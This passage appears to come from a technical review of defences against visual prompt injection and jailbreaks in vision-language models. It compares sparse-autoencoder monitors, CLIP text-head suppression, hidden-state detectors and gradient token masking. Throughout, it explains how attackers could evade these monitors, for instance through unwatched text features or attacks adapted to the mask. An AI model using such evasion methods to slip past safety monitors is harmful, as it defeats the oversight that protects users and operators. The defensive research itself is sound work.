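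Even harmless edits, in which a language model replaced one word with a synonym, reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%. But these edits never switched a chosen unit on or off, so the strongest units are fairly stable unless someone attacks them.

Li and colleagues checked whether the underlying model had changed as well. They trained simple classifiers on its dense activations to recognise properties such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. On this evidence, the SAE was more fragile than its input activations, and Li and colleagues doubt that SAEs suit monitoring without some way to remove the noise. But the comparison favours the dense classifiers, because the attacks targeted only the SAE, and attacks aimed at the classifiers might have made them miss more too.

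These results apply only partly to images. One token is a large share of a ten-word sentence, whereas a perturbation attack changes every pixel a little. An attacker can adjust pixels in much finer steps than words, which should make the search easier. But Li and colleagues' attacker only had to change the SAE's activations, while an attacker facing SAEgis has to change the VLM's interpretation of the image and keep the activations of 256 units low at three layers.

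For vision, the closest equivalent is a preliminary experiment by Stevinson and colleagues on a 12-layer CLIP encoder. They collected 10,000 pairs of photographs. Each pair had an original that the model classified correctly and an attacked version that it misclassified, with no colour value changed by more than about 5/255. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. If the SAE had filtered out the attack, the model would have classified the attacked photographs correctly.

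| SAE inserted at | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 2 | 99% | 2% |
| Layer 5 | 99% | 1% |
| Layer 8 | 99% | 1% |
| Layer 11 | 86% | 11% |

The attacks almost always survived SAE reconstruction, although nobody had designed them to. Only the last row shows much recovery, and there the SAE also damaged clean images. These results fit SAEgis's finding that reconstruction error is nearly useless for detection. They also give some support to the idea behind SAEgis, because an attack that survives reconstruction must be present somewhere in the active units. Stevinson and colleagues compared the active units in clean, attacked and randomly noisy images, but did not build a detector or try to hide the attack from the SAE.

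Retraining the encoder may not make the units more stable either. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier further on strongly blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred ones from 65% to 75%. But the similarities between the SAE activations for each photograph and those for its blurred copy had almost the same distribution as before the extra training. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, blur is not an attack, and Gorton and Lewis's results suggest that training on optimised attacks may act differently.

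### The SAE as a bottleneck

SAEs also appear to make attacks harder when the model has to compute with the SAE's output. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted an SAE into one middle layer of each of six language models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and passed only the reconstruction to later layers. They then ran jailbreak attacks that add an optimised string to a harmful request. The median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for a gradient-based attack and from 19% to 10% for a gradient-free search.

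The attacks had full access to the models, and the gradients passed through the SAE, so this was a fairer test than most detectors have had. However, the text describes the 19% as the result of attacks optimised against the model with its SAE, while the main figure's caption calls it a transfer result, which would be a much easier test to pass. The attacks also kept their standard settings, including 500 optimisation steps, and the history of image detectors suggests that an attack redesigned for the defence might do better. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an SAE can hinder an attacker.

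Sparser SAEs seem to block more attacks. Saiyed and colleagues took strings optimised on ordinary models and tried them on Gemma 2 9B with an SAE inserted. Only 0.9% of the attacks worked when the SAE had an average of 11 active units per token, compared with 21.2% when it had 310. This may help explain why attacks survived in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment, which used Joseph and colleagues' much less sparse SAEs for CLIP. A sparser SAE might remove more of an attack, but it would also discard more of the image, and a computer-use agent needs fine detail to read small text and click in the right place.

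A detector could be harder to evade if the SAE were a bottleneck, so that the model continued from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. When the model keeps the original activations and only the detector reads the SAE, an attack can act through whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. With a bottleneck, the attack has to act through units that the detector can inspect, although the attacker could still choose units outside the selected 256. Saiyed and colleagues tested the SAE only as a filter, without a detector attached.

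### Detecting unfamiliar images instead of attacks

SAEgis uses known attacks to select which units to monitor. Two other 2026 studies use SAEs to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. Their detectors need only ordinary images, so they do not depend on a list of attack methods.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a TopK SAE with 7,680 units, 128 of them active, on the vector that a vision transformer uses to classify a whole photograph. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they averaged the unit activations over the training images and kept the top 15% of units as the class's profile. A new image gets a score that compares its activations on those units with the profile of whichever class the model assigns to it:

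D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is unit i's share of the image's total activation on the profile units, and qᵢ is its share in the profile. If the profile is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an image with shares (0.65, 0.25, 0.1) scores 0.008, and a flatter one with shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.23.

The score relies on a pattern that Oh and colleagues found in unfamiliar images. A picture of an unknown plant that the model labels "plant pot" activates the plant-pot units, but more weakly and more evenly than a real plant pot. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, the detector missed 41% of unfamiliar images on average and 82% in the hardest set, whose subjects are close to those of ImageNet. The best method without an SAE missed 43% on average, only slightly more.

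*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs at several layers. Its detector scores an image by the cosine similarity between the image's unit activations and the average activations for its predicted class, averaged over the layers. With a similar vision transformer and the same threshold, it missed only 26% of unfamiliar images. Much of the apparent improvement comes from easier test sets, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. On the five test sets that both groups used, it missed an average of 39%, compared with 41% for Oh and colleagues' detector.

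Their comparison of layers is more useful for attack detection. In the last layer, photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar faults looked much like clean ones, but in some earlier layers they formed clearly separate groups. One set of photographs of unfamiliar objects, however, was easiest to recognise at the last layer. SAEgis showed a similar division between local traces in the first block and changes in meaning in later blocks, which strengthens the case for monitoring several layers. This may not require an SAE, because a nearest-neighbour detector also improved when Karmacharya and colleagues gave it raw activations from earlier layers.

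A miss rate of 39% to 41% at a 5% false-positive rate would be poor for an attack detector, even if nobody tried to evade it. Neither group's benchmarks include images optimised to fool the classifier. Such images may well be harder to catch than accidental anomalies, since an attack that pushes a photograph towards "plant pot" raises the activity of the units whose activity is normal for that class under both scores. The 2017 density score failed on CIFAR-10 for a related reason. An attacker could also match the proportions in a class's profile by copying the features of a real image from that class.

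Unfamiliarity is probably the wrong thing to look for with text in images. One of the CLIP units that Lim and colleagues examined responds to the printed word "MILK", whether or not there is milk in the picture. Units like this would be active on almost any ordinary screenshot.

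## Finding and suppressing CLIP's text-reading features

An attack made of text may contain nothing unfamiliar, but a model can follow the written instruction only if its vision encoder represents the words. A defender who knew which features carry text could monitor them, and an attacker who kept those features inactive to avoid detection would also make the attack fail.

The best reason to think that a feature detector could withstand adaptive attackers is that a text attack has to get its instruction to the language model as words. An attacker using perturbations, by contrast, can usually find one that the detector misses. Suppose that r(x) measures how clearly the features of image x convey text, and that the model never follows an instruction when r(x) is below some level ρ. A detector that flags every image with r(x) ≥ ρ then catches every successful text attack, even if the attacker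 has the detector's weights.

This works only if r covers every route by which words can reach the language model, because an attacker would look for any it missed. The detector also has to be usable even though it flags harmless text.

### Unreadable text rarely works

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested how attacks depend on the legibility of text in an image. They printed 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection in black on white images, each in twelve font sizes, and asked four VLMs to follow the instructions in the image. Compliance rose between 6 pixels, the smallest size, and about 10 pixels, where it levelled off. Over that range, it went from 0.3% to roughly 6% for GPT-4o, from 1.2% to roughly 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 15% to roughly 74% for Mistral-Large-3, and from 24% to roughly 45% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Heavy blur on 20-pixel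 text reduced Claude's rate from 18% to 0.7%.

They also measured how closely each image matched its own text, using two embedding models, which turn images and text into comparable vectors. If E(I) is the vector for the image and T(p) the vector for its text, both scaled to length one, the distance is

d = ‖E(I) − T(p)‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ),

where θ is the angle between them. With one of the models, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which means that the cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the VLM.

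Most of this correlation comes from the difference between text the models can read and text they can't. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages for JinaCLIP give correlations of −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. Once the text was legible, its content mattered more. One family of jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-4o 38% of the time as 20-pixel images, while another never succeeded, even though its images were closer to their text. The correlations also compare averages over 1,000 images, so they don't show how well the distance predicts the result for a single image.

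The experiment supports the first step of the argument, that an attack fails if the model can't read it. It doesn't provide a detector, because a defender would need to know the attack's text to compute d, and a picture of a harmless shopping list can match its own text just as well.

### From multimodal neurons to sparse features

The search for text features in CLIP goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021), which described neurons that respond to a concept both in pictures and as a written word. The paper also demonstrated typographic attacks on CLIP. If one neuron responds both to a tiger and to the word "tiger", later layers can't use that neuron to tell the two apart.

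Joseph and colleagues looked for SAE units that respond to text regardless of what it says. They compared each unit's average activation on photographs with and without an added word, and kept the units for which the difference exceeded a threshold. They then added units with directions close to those of the units already selected, and set the resulting 495 of 49,152 units to zero in the last layer of a small CLIP encoder. SAEgis later selected its units by a similar comparison of average activations.

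They tested the result on three sets of images, mostly everyday objects with a misleading word on a sticky note: RTA-100 (1,000 images), Disentangling (about 180) and PAINT (110). Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 54% to 79% on Disentangling and from 63% to 67% on PAINT. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token for CLIP's text encoder, reached 73%, 83% and 66%. On its own, Joseph and colleagues' method leads only on PAINT, by one point, a difference of about one photograph, although they describe their results as state of the art. The two methods together reached 73%, 88% and 67%.

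### Attention heads that copy text

Later work studied attention heads instead of single units. CLIP's image encoder processes an extra vector, the class token, alongside the image patch vectors. CLIP then compares the final class token with captions. In each layer, several attention heads copy information from the patches to the class token, each with its own weights.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first located the layers where text reaches the class token. They put wrong labels on photographs and trained simple classifiers at each layer to recover either the object or the written label. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the written label stayed low in the early layers, rose steeply in the second half and passed 99% in the last layer of every encoder they tested.

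Dyslexify then scores each head by the share of its attention to patches that falls on text. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the class token, 40% to patches with text and 10% to other patches, its score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Starting with the highest-scoring head, Dyslexify removes the heads' contributions to the class token one at a time, keeping each change if it improves accuracy on attacked images. It stops before accuracy on clean images falls by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped. It removed 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any encoder.

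Hufe and colleagues also showed that these heads cause the error rather than merely react to text. Moving the heads' attention from the patches to the class token reduced the written label's influence on CLIP's answer, and moving it towards the patches increased that influence.

On ImageNet photographs with an added label, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points across five encoders, for example from 46.9% to 66.8% in the smallest. Accuracy on three clean datasets usually changed by less than a point, and fell by at most 1.74 points. But accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8.6 to 30.5 points, and Hufe and colleagues advise against using the modified encoders for tasks where reading text is useful.

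Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence on the same attacked photographs, in which they ran ordinary text-detection software on each image and blurred any text it found. This was more accurate than Dyslexify for all five encoders, in one case 79.6% compared with 68.8%, and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The software has to process every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are switched off. Still, a feature-level text detector would need to improve on this baseline, and text-recognition software can also identify the words.

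### Finding the heads without labelled objects

A head may attend to text without passing on what the text says. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore consider what each head copies as well as where it attends. For a direction u in the head's output, let Aⱼ be the attention to patch j, and let Vⱼ be the strength of u in the information that the head takes from that patch. The head's output along u is F = Σ AⱼVⱼ. If sⱼ is the attention score of patch j before normalisation, then

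∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

This is positive when more attention to patch j would strengthen the output along u.

Suppose a head gives attention of 0.5 to a text patch, 0.3 to a dog patch and 0.2 to a background patch, and the patches have strengths of 4, 3 and 0. Then F = 2.9, and the three derivatives are 0.55, 0.03 and −0.58. The method replaces negative values with zero and averages separately over text patches and other patches, which gives 0.55 and 0.015. The text attribution score is the text's share of their sum, 0.55/0.565, or about 0.97.

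An SAE could supply the directions, but this method draws them at random and averages the scores. The justification is that some random directions will pick out text by chance. If 1% do, about 300 directions give a 95% chance of including at least one. This calculation only loosely explains the method, which averages over all the directions instead of selecting the ones that pick out text.

The search uses 1,280 unlabelled photographs with software-added text at known positions, and takes less than a minute per encoder. By default, a head counts as a text head if its score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. The defence then moves the head's attention from the patches to the class token.

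In November 2026, the same group returned to trained dictionaries in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what an attention layer will add to the vectors instead of reconstructing its own input. Each attention head has its own set of units.

The units offer a second way to recognise text heads, without adding text to images. CLIP represents the images that most activate a unit for Siamese cats similarly, but the images that most activate a text unit may have nothing in common except writing. If the top images for a head's units are unusually dissimilar on average, the head is probably a text head.

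The table gives each paper's own measurements of average accuracy under attack for five CLIP encoders, with the gain over the undefended encoders in brackets. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. The gated version switches off a text head only when its output is larger than usual.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean photographs |
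|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexify | 68.5% (+13.5) | 70.7% (+19.4) | 72.2% (+17.8) | −0.2 |
| Random directions | 71.7% (+16.5) | 78.7% (+27.3) | 74.7% (+20.0) | −0.5 |
| Transcoder, text attribution | 70.8% (+15.6) | 75.8% (+30.1) | 71.6% (+16.5) | −0.4 |
| Transcoder, image similarity | 69.9% (+14.8) | 82.4% (+36.8) | 70.9% (+15.8) | −1.0 |
| Transcoder, image similarity, gated | 67.7% (+12.5) | 76.8% (+31.1) | 68.4% (+13.3) | −0.2 |

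The transcoder's largest gain is 46.9 points (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 54.4), for one encoder on Disentangling, the set with about 180 photographs. Part of this gain reflects a low starting point. The November paper reports an undefended accuracy of 39.4% for this encoder, compared with 46.1% in the July paper. The final accuracies are closer, at 86.2% for the transcoder and 82.2% for random directions.

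On RTA-100, by far the largest of the three sets, random directions did slightly better than either version of the transcoder. A trained dictionary therefore seems unnecessary for finding the heads, although the image-similarity test needs one. That test also reduced clean accuracy the most, by 3.3 points for the largest encoder, even though the abstract gives 1% as the upper limit.

Liu and colleagues ran a control that was missing from the evaluation of AmI, the detector built on neurons for facial features. They switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads, twenty times for each encoder. On edited ImageNet photographs with misleading text, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, while switching off the heads selected by image similarity gave gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points. Switching off random heads also reduced clean accuracy far more. In CLIP, the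 method therefore finds the relevant heads better than random selection does.

### Small effects in vision-language models

These results concern CLIP as a classifier, which uses only the class token. Many VLMs pass the patch vectors to the language model, and Hufe and colleagues warn that these vectors may still carry the text. Liu's group therefore removed the whole output of the selected heads when they tested VLMs on multiple-choice questions from RIO-Bench about pictures with misleading text.

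The gains were much smaller than in CLIP. In the July paper, Liu and colleagues raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5.

The November paper suggests that the selected heads matter less in these models. With Gemma 3 12B, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well as removing the selected ones on two of the three difficulty levels. With InternVL3.5 8B, removing all the selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most three out of 3,166 at each level. The misleading text had about as much influence as before, so it must have reached the language model through other features.

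### Text outside the watched features

Even in CLIP, the selected heads don't carry all of the information about text. After Dyslexify, the largest encoder still recognised 54% of the words in the easier version of the reading test, down from 75%. In the July paper, the five encoders still named the written label for 7–13% of the edited ImageNet photographs, down from 31–37%.

An attacker can look for text-carrying features that a detector doesn't monitor. Suppose two features carry text, and the language model follows an instruction in an image when their activations add up to at least 10. A detector flags an image when the first feature's activation exceeds 4. It would catch ordinary printed text with activations of 8 and 5, but miss an equally effective image with activations of 3 and 8. A detector that flagged sums of at least 10 would catch every effective image.

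The argument that an attack must activate the features it uses therefore holds only for a detector that measures whatever the language model relies on. These methods instead select features that respond to added text or affect CLIP's choice of label.

None of the four papers includes, among its main results, an attack optimised against its own defence. Hufe and colleagues call such a test infeasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. This is a weak reason to omit it, because an attacker can improve the wording by trial and error, as AgentTypo did, and can vary the text's colour and the surrounding pixels almost continuously. Hufe and colleagues themselves warn that someone could craft images that increase the text heads' attention to patches. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, have since optimised images of text. Cisco's blog post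 about the work, *Reading Between the Pixels*, reports that text too degraded for people to read can become readable to a model.

In the November paper, Liu and colleagues list several ways an attacker might get around their defence, including handwriting, extreme distortion, very faint text and using heads outside the selected set. They tested none of these. They did try to disrupt the step that finds the heads by adding the same few words to many of the images it uses. For one encoder, the correlation between the image-similarity ranking and the heads' measured effects fell from 0.28 to zero. But the defender chooses those images, so an attacker could rarely do this.

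### Detecting text is not detecting attacks

Suppression removes some of the encoder's ability to read, which is acceptable when text is irrelevant to the task. Hufe and colleagues give the example of a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer. Adding a misleading label to the photographs lowered its accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. But a computer-use agent given the same treatment would struggle to read buttons and messages. Neither of the papers by Liu's group measured how much reading ability the VLMs lost.

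Detection suits agents better than suppression because it leaves the ability to read intact. Hufe and colleagues came close to testing this in one experiment. They took the head with the highest text score in the smallest encoder and used its total attention to patches to separate photographs with an added label from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.887. When they inspected the originals that drew high attention, they found incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright notices. The head was therefore better at detecting text than the AUROC suggests, but it also responded to harmless text.

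The gated defence also contains a detector. For each selected head, it computes

z = (φ(x) − μ)/σ,

where φ(x) is the size of the head's contribution to the class token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that size on photographs without text. It switches the head off when z exceeds a threshold θ. The best threshold for CLIP ranged from 0.25 to 1.5, depending on the encoder and the way of selecting heads, and for all three VLMs it was 0.25. If z followed a normal distribution, each head would pass a threshold of 0.25 on about 40% of text-free photographs. Switching off a head unnecessarily does little harm, but an alarm that went off so often would be useless.

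Even with a stricter threshold, these heads are unlikely to distinguish an instruction from other text, such as a headline, because they respond to how writing looks. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads by text attribution hardly changed in one encoder (rank correlation 0.98) and stayed similar in another (0.79).

On a computer screen, such a detector would raise an alarm almost constantly. It would be more useful where text is rare, as in photographs of skin. Some other medical images do contain text, though. X-rays, for example, often carry an "R" to mark the right side.

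Other features of the encoder may represent more of what the text means, and a defender could train a detector on those. But in a typical VLM, the encoder doesn't receive the user's request. Suppose a screenshot shows an email asking the reader to send an invoice to a new address. If the user told the agent to do what the email asks, sending the invoice is the task, but if the user asked only for a summary, the same sentence can act as an injection. The encoder computes identical features E(x) in both cases, so every detector of the form s(E(x)) gives both the same score and must be wrong about one of them. Separating the two cases requires activations that depend on both the image and the request, which in this design first arise inside the language model.

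## Hidden-state detectors for visual prompt injection

A detector that reads the language model's layers has access to the user's request as well as the image, so it could in principle distinguish instructions the user asked for from those a webpage added. Most detectors of this kind target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but SALLIE also covers injected instructions.

### How SALLIE scores an input

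*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) records one vector from each layer of the language model, taken from the residual stream at the last position of the input. The residual stream is the running representation that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The last position can draw on all earlier ones, so these vectors can reflect the image, the request and the developer's instructions. SALLIE needs a single pass through the model and classifies the input before the model generates any output.

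Azov and colleagues stored these vectors for about 44,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks. The collection mixes text and images, and includes 2,022 images with injected instructions. For a new input, SALLIE finds the k stored vectors that are most similar to the new one at each layer, by cosine similarity, and computes the share that belong to attacks. It then averages the shares over a range of consecutive layers:

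p̄(x) = (1/|L|) · Σ mₗ(x)/k,

where L is the set of layers in the range, the sum runs over those layers, and mₗ(x) is the number of attacks among the k neighbours at layer l. SALLIE flags the input if p̄(x) reaches a threshold τ. With k = 5 and three layers where 5, 4 and 2 of the neighbours are attacks, the shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, and the average is 0.73.

The detector has four settings: k, the layer range, the threshold and optional PCA compression of the vectors. Images and text each have their own settings. Azov and colleagues compare three ways of choosing them. The shared regime uses the same settings for every model, with the layer range expressed as a fraction of the model's depth. The threshold-only regime keeps the other shared settings but chooses a new threshold for each model. Full calibration chooses all four settings for each model. In every regime, they choose settings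 that miss as few validation attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. Only 1,000 of the harmless validation inputs contain images, so this limit allows one false alarm on images.

### Near-perfect detection and 140 misses

The visual test has 646 attacks and 460 harmless images. The attacks are 306 injections from VPI-Bench, a benchmark for computer-use agents, 140 injections that Azov and colleagues took from the text benchmark ASTRA and printed onto images, and 200 jailbreaks that show a harmful request as text. The table gives F1 for the shared regime and error rates for the other two regimes.

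| Model | Shared: F1 | Threshold only: attacks missed | Threshold only: false alarms | Full calibration: attacks missed | Full calibration: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 45.5% | 0% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.68 | 3.6% | 0.7% | not tested | not tested |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.43 | 77.2% | 0.2% | 71.8% | 0% |

The Gemma 4 result is the best evidence that the method transfers, because Azov and colleagues chose the shared settings using only Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3. A new threshold alone raised F1 for Gemma 4 from 0.68 to 0.98.

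More tuning did not always help. For Phi-3.5, full calibration set the threshold at 0.06, so SALLIE flagged an image when as few as about 6% of its neighbours were attacks. That setting met the 0.1% false-alarm limit on the validation images, but the rate was about a hundred times higher on the test images and 37% on one set of 60 harmless images. A thousand harmless images are probably too few for choosing four settings at once.

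A detector with zero false alarms on 460 images in the table could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.8%, at 95% confidence. That rate would be high for an agent that checks every screenshot.

Averages over all attacks also conceal failures on particular ones. With Gemma 3, the fully calibrated detector caught 99% of the VPI-Bench injections but missed all 140 of the ASTRA ones, even though nobody had designed those images to evade it. When Azov and colleagues averaged the hidden-state vectors over all positions instead of using the last one, the detector caught 76% of the ASTRA images. Gemma 3's hidden states therefore contained information that distinguished these images, but SALLIE was using the wrong position. Averaging over positions is not a general solution, because it caused false alarms on more than 80% of harmless text inputs.

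Detection depends at least as much on the model as on the detector. RCS, an earlier detector that learns a projection of the activations before comparing neighbours, missed about 1% of visual injections with Phi-3.5 and 89% with SmolVLM2.

### How much of the score comes from the image?

The harmless test images come from datasets of questions about pictures such as photographs and charts. The attacks come with other kinds of text, including system instructions and tool descriptions. A detector could therefore separate the two groups by recognising the difference in context, without recognising an injection.

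One of the baselines, EEG-Defender, suggests that this happens. It is a text detector and received only the words that accompanied each image, yet it caught all of the visual jailbreaks and 91% of the visual injections, while flagging 53% of the harmless inputs. Flagging 53% of inputs at random would catch only 53% of the attacks, so the accompanying text alone contains considerable information about which inputs are attacks.

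SALLIE also did worse when harmless and malicious inputs were more alike. In the text tests, both came from the same sources, such as hotel reviews with and without an injected instruction. The fully calibrated detector missed 32% of these injections with Phi-3.5 and 25% with Gemma 3, even though its stored examples included other injections from the same benchmark. The visual results would probably be weaker if the harmless images were ordinary screenshots from agents at work.

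A direct test of these detectors' main advantage would show the model the same screenshot with two requests, one that makes the visible instruction legitimate and one that does not. Azov and colleagues did not run this test, but they did compare SALLIE with the simple alternative of asking another model whether an input is an attack. GPT-4.1 mini missed 23% of the visual injections and flagged 0.2% of the harmless images. That is better than SALLIE with Gemma 3 or SmolVLM2, but worse than SALLIE with Phi-3.5 when only the threshold was adjusted.

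### Refusal words, attention and reconstruction errors

Other detectors look for more specific signals. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, start from the idea that a model may begin to represent a refusal even when a jailbreak finally makes it comply. They convert the vector hₗ at the last position of each layer into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and compare these scores with a vector r that has ones for words such as "sorry" and "illegal" and zeros elsewhere:

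Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖).

The detector uses twelve example prompts, half of them unsafe, to choose layers, then adds up the similarities across those layers. Its average AUROC on text and image jailbreaks was 0.92 for LLaVA-1.6, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL.

When Azov and colleagues tested HiddenDetect with their strict limit on false alarms, it missed 89% of the VPI-Bench injections, 97% of the ASTRA ones and all 200 visual jailbreaks. The action an injection is meant to trigger is often one the model would not normally refuse, such as sending an email, so there is little reason to expect refusal words to become more likely. This explains only the missed injections. The strict threshold is a more likely reason for the missed jailbreaks, which come from a collection on which Jiang and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.85.

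*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a baseline for SAEgis, uses attention instead. It gives the model an irrelevant question about each image, such as "Is there a clock?", and records the attention on each image vector as the model begins to answer. A linear classifier then uses these numbers to separate clean images from perturbed ones. In the main tests, the classifier caught more than 90% of perturbations as strong as those used in training, 83% when the attacker could change colour values only half as much, and 38% when the attacker could change them a quarter as much. The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of 1% on photographs from the training collection and 10% on ImageNet photographs. PIP also loses the advantage of reading the language model, because it replaces the user's request with a fixed question.

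*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe. The training examples are plain harmful requests and harmless questions, with no jailbreaks. An autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the layer-by-layer probabilities for harmless inputs, and a large reconstruction error counts as a sign of attack. A jailbreak disguised well enough to get an answer may still raise some of the middle-layer probabilities.

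Across six kinds of jailbreak, the average AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 for three models. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, average recall was only 49% for LLaVA, 76% for Qwen2.5-VL and 72% for CogVLM. For one attack, MML, recall was zero on all three models despite AUROC values of 0.88 to 0.96, because a few harmless inputs scored higher than every MML attack. MML shows the model mirrored text and a scrambled list of words, which the model must put back together to find the harmful request. The request may not be clear from the activations until the model has partly reconstructed it.

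Scores like these also depend heavily on the test. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a separate text on the same method, reports an average AUROC of 0.9999 on five attacks, including MML. The competing detectors' scores also differ between the two texts, so the test data probably do too.

| Detector | Signal | Examples used to build it | Attacks tested | Adaptive tests |
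|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE | Similarity to stored activations | 64,000 labelled inputs, including attacks | Jailbreaks and injections, in text and images | None |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to refusal words | Harmful prompts to collect the words, 12 prompts to choose layers | Jailbreaks, in text and images | None |
| PIP | Attention to the image during an irrelevant question | 5,000 photographs and their perturbed copies | Perturbations | None |
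| Learning to Detect | Unusual pattern of safety estimates across layers | Plain safe and unsafe requests | Six kinds of jailbreak | None |

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may evade their detector, and Liang and colleagues write that their evaluation cannot account for attacks that manipulate internal representations.

### Masking the parts of an image that an attack needs

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, ICML 2026) did test its defence, which removes part of the image instead of raising an alarm, against an informed attacker. The paper first took images with perturbations that made a VLM produce an attacker's text, and replaced short runs of neighbouring image vectors with zeros. Most of these replacements made no difference, but a few stopped the attack, so its success depended on a small number of vectors even though the perturbation covered the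 whole image.

Their method, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find those vectors without knowing what the attacker wants. Let eⱼ be the image vector at position j, and let h₁ be the vector in the language model's last layer from which it predicts the first token of its answer. The score

sⱼ = ‖∇_{eⱼ} ‖h₁‖‖

measures how strongly a small change in eⱼ would affect the length of h₁. GTM sets the 5% of image vectors with the highest scores to zero, and the model answers from the rest. This raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

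A simpler score would use the probability of the first token, but this can fail when the attacker's text begins with the same word as a normal answer. If the model gives that word a probability p of 0.999, the derivative of log p with respect to the word's logit is 1 − p, or 0.001, so the gradient almost vanishes and carries little information about the rest of the attack. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that their score ranks image vectors in nearly the same order as the attacker's full objective would. But they assume that the direction driving the rest of the attacker's text is roughly parallel to h₁, which is much of what they need to prove. In experiments where the first words matched, 24.6% of attacks succeeded with GTM, compared with 30.9% with the simpler score. When the first words differed, both scores reduced success to 0.9%.

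GTM worked well overall against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. One family of attacks succeeded 91% to 99.6% of the time against three undefended models, but at most 1.6% of the time with GTM. GTM cut the success rate of fixed-position patches from almost 100% to zero, though one kind of moving patch still succeeded 13.6% of the time, down from 48.2%. It was less effective against jailbreaks that combine a changed image with adversarial text, and three such methods still succeeded 10% to 25% of the time.

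The appendix of *Localize and Neutralize* reports that GTM lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 62.3 to 56.8, and its accuracy at recognising tiny objects from 67.6% to 61.8%. GTM masks the same share of every image, so this loss affects harmless images too. The paper's summary on the conference website, however, describes the model's usefulness as preserved.

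### When the attacker knows about the mask

Zhang, Ma and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of GTM and tried three strategies. One adds the scores of the most influential vectors to the attack's objective as a penalty, so that the attack spreads its influence more widely. Another applies GTM at every step of the search, so the attack can use only what remains after masking. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded.

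| Largest change to a colour value | No defence | GTM, ordinary attack | GTM, penalty | GTM, mask applied during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| 64/256 | 68.2% | 0% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded between 19% and 32% of the time, compared with at most 1% for those who did not. Attacks had depended on a few vectors partly because they were not designed to avoid doing so. GTM still blocked more than half of the attacks that worked without it, a better result than many of the earlier detectors achieved, although the perturbations were several times larger than the 8/255 often used in tests.

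The third strategy replaces the mask with a smooth approximation so that the attacker can use gradient descent, but it made no progress in 10,000 steps. The failure may be due to a poor objective, as in the first attack on the dropout detector in 2017, rather than a strong defence.

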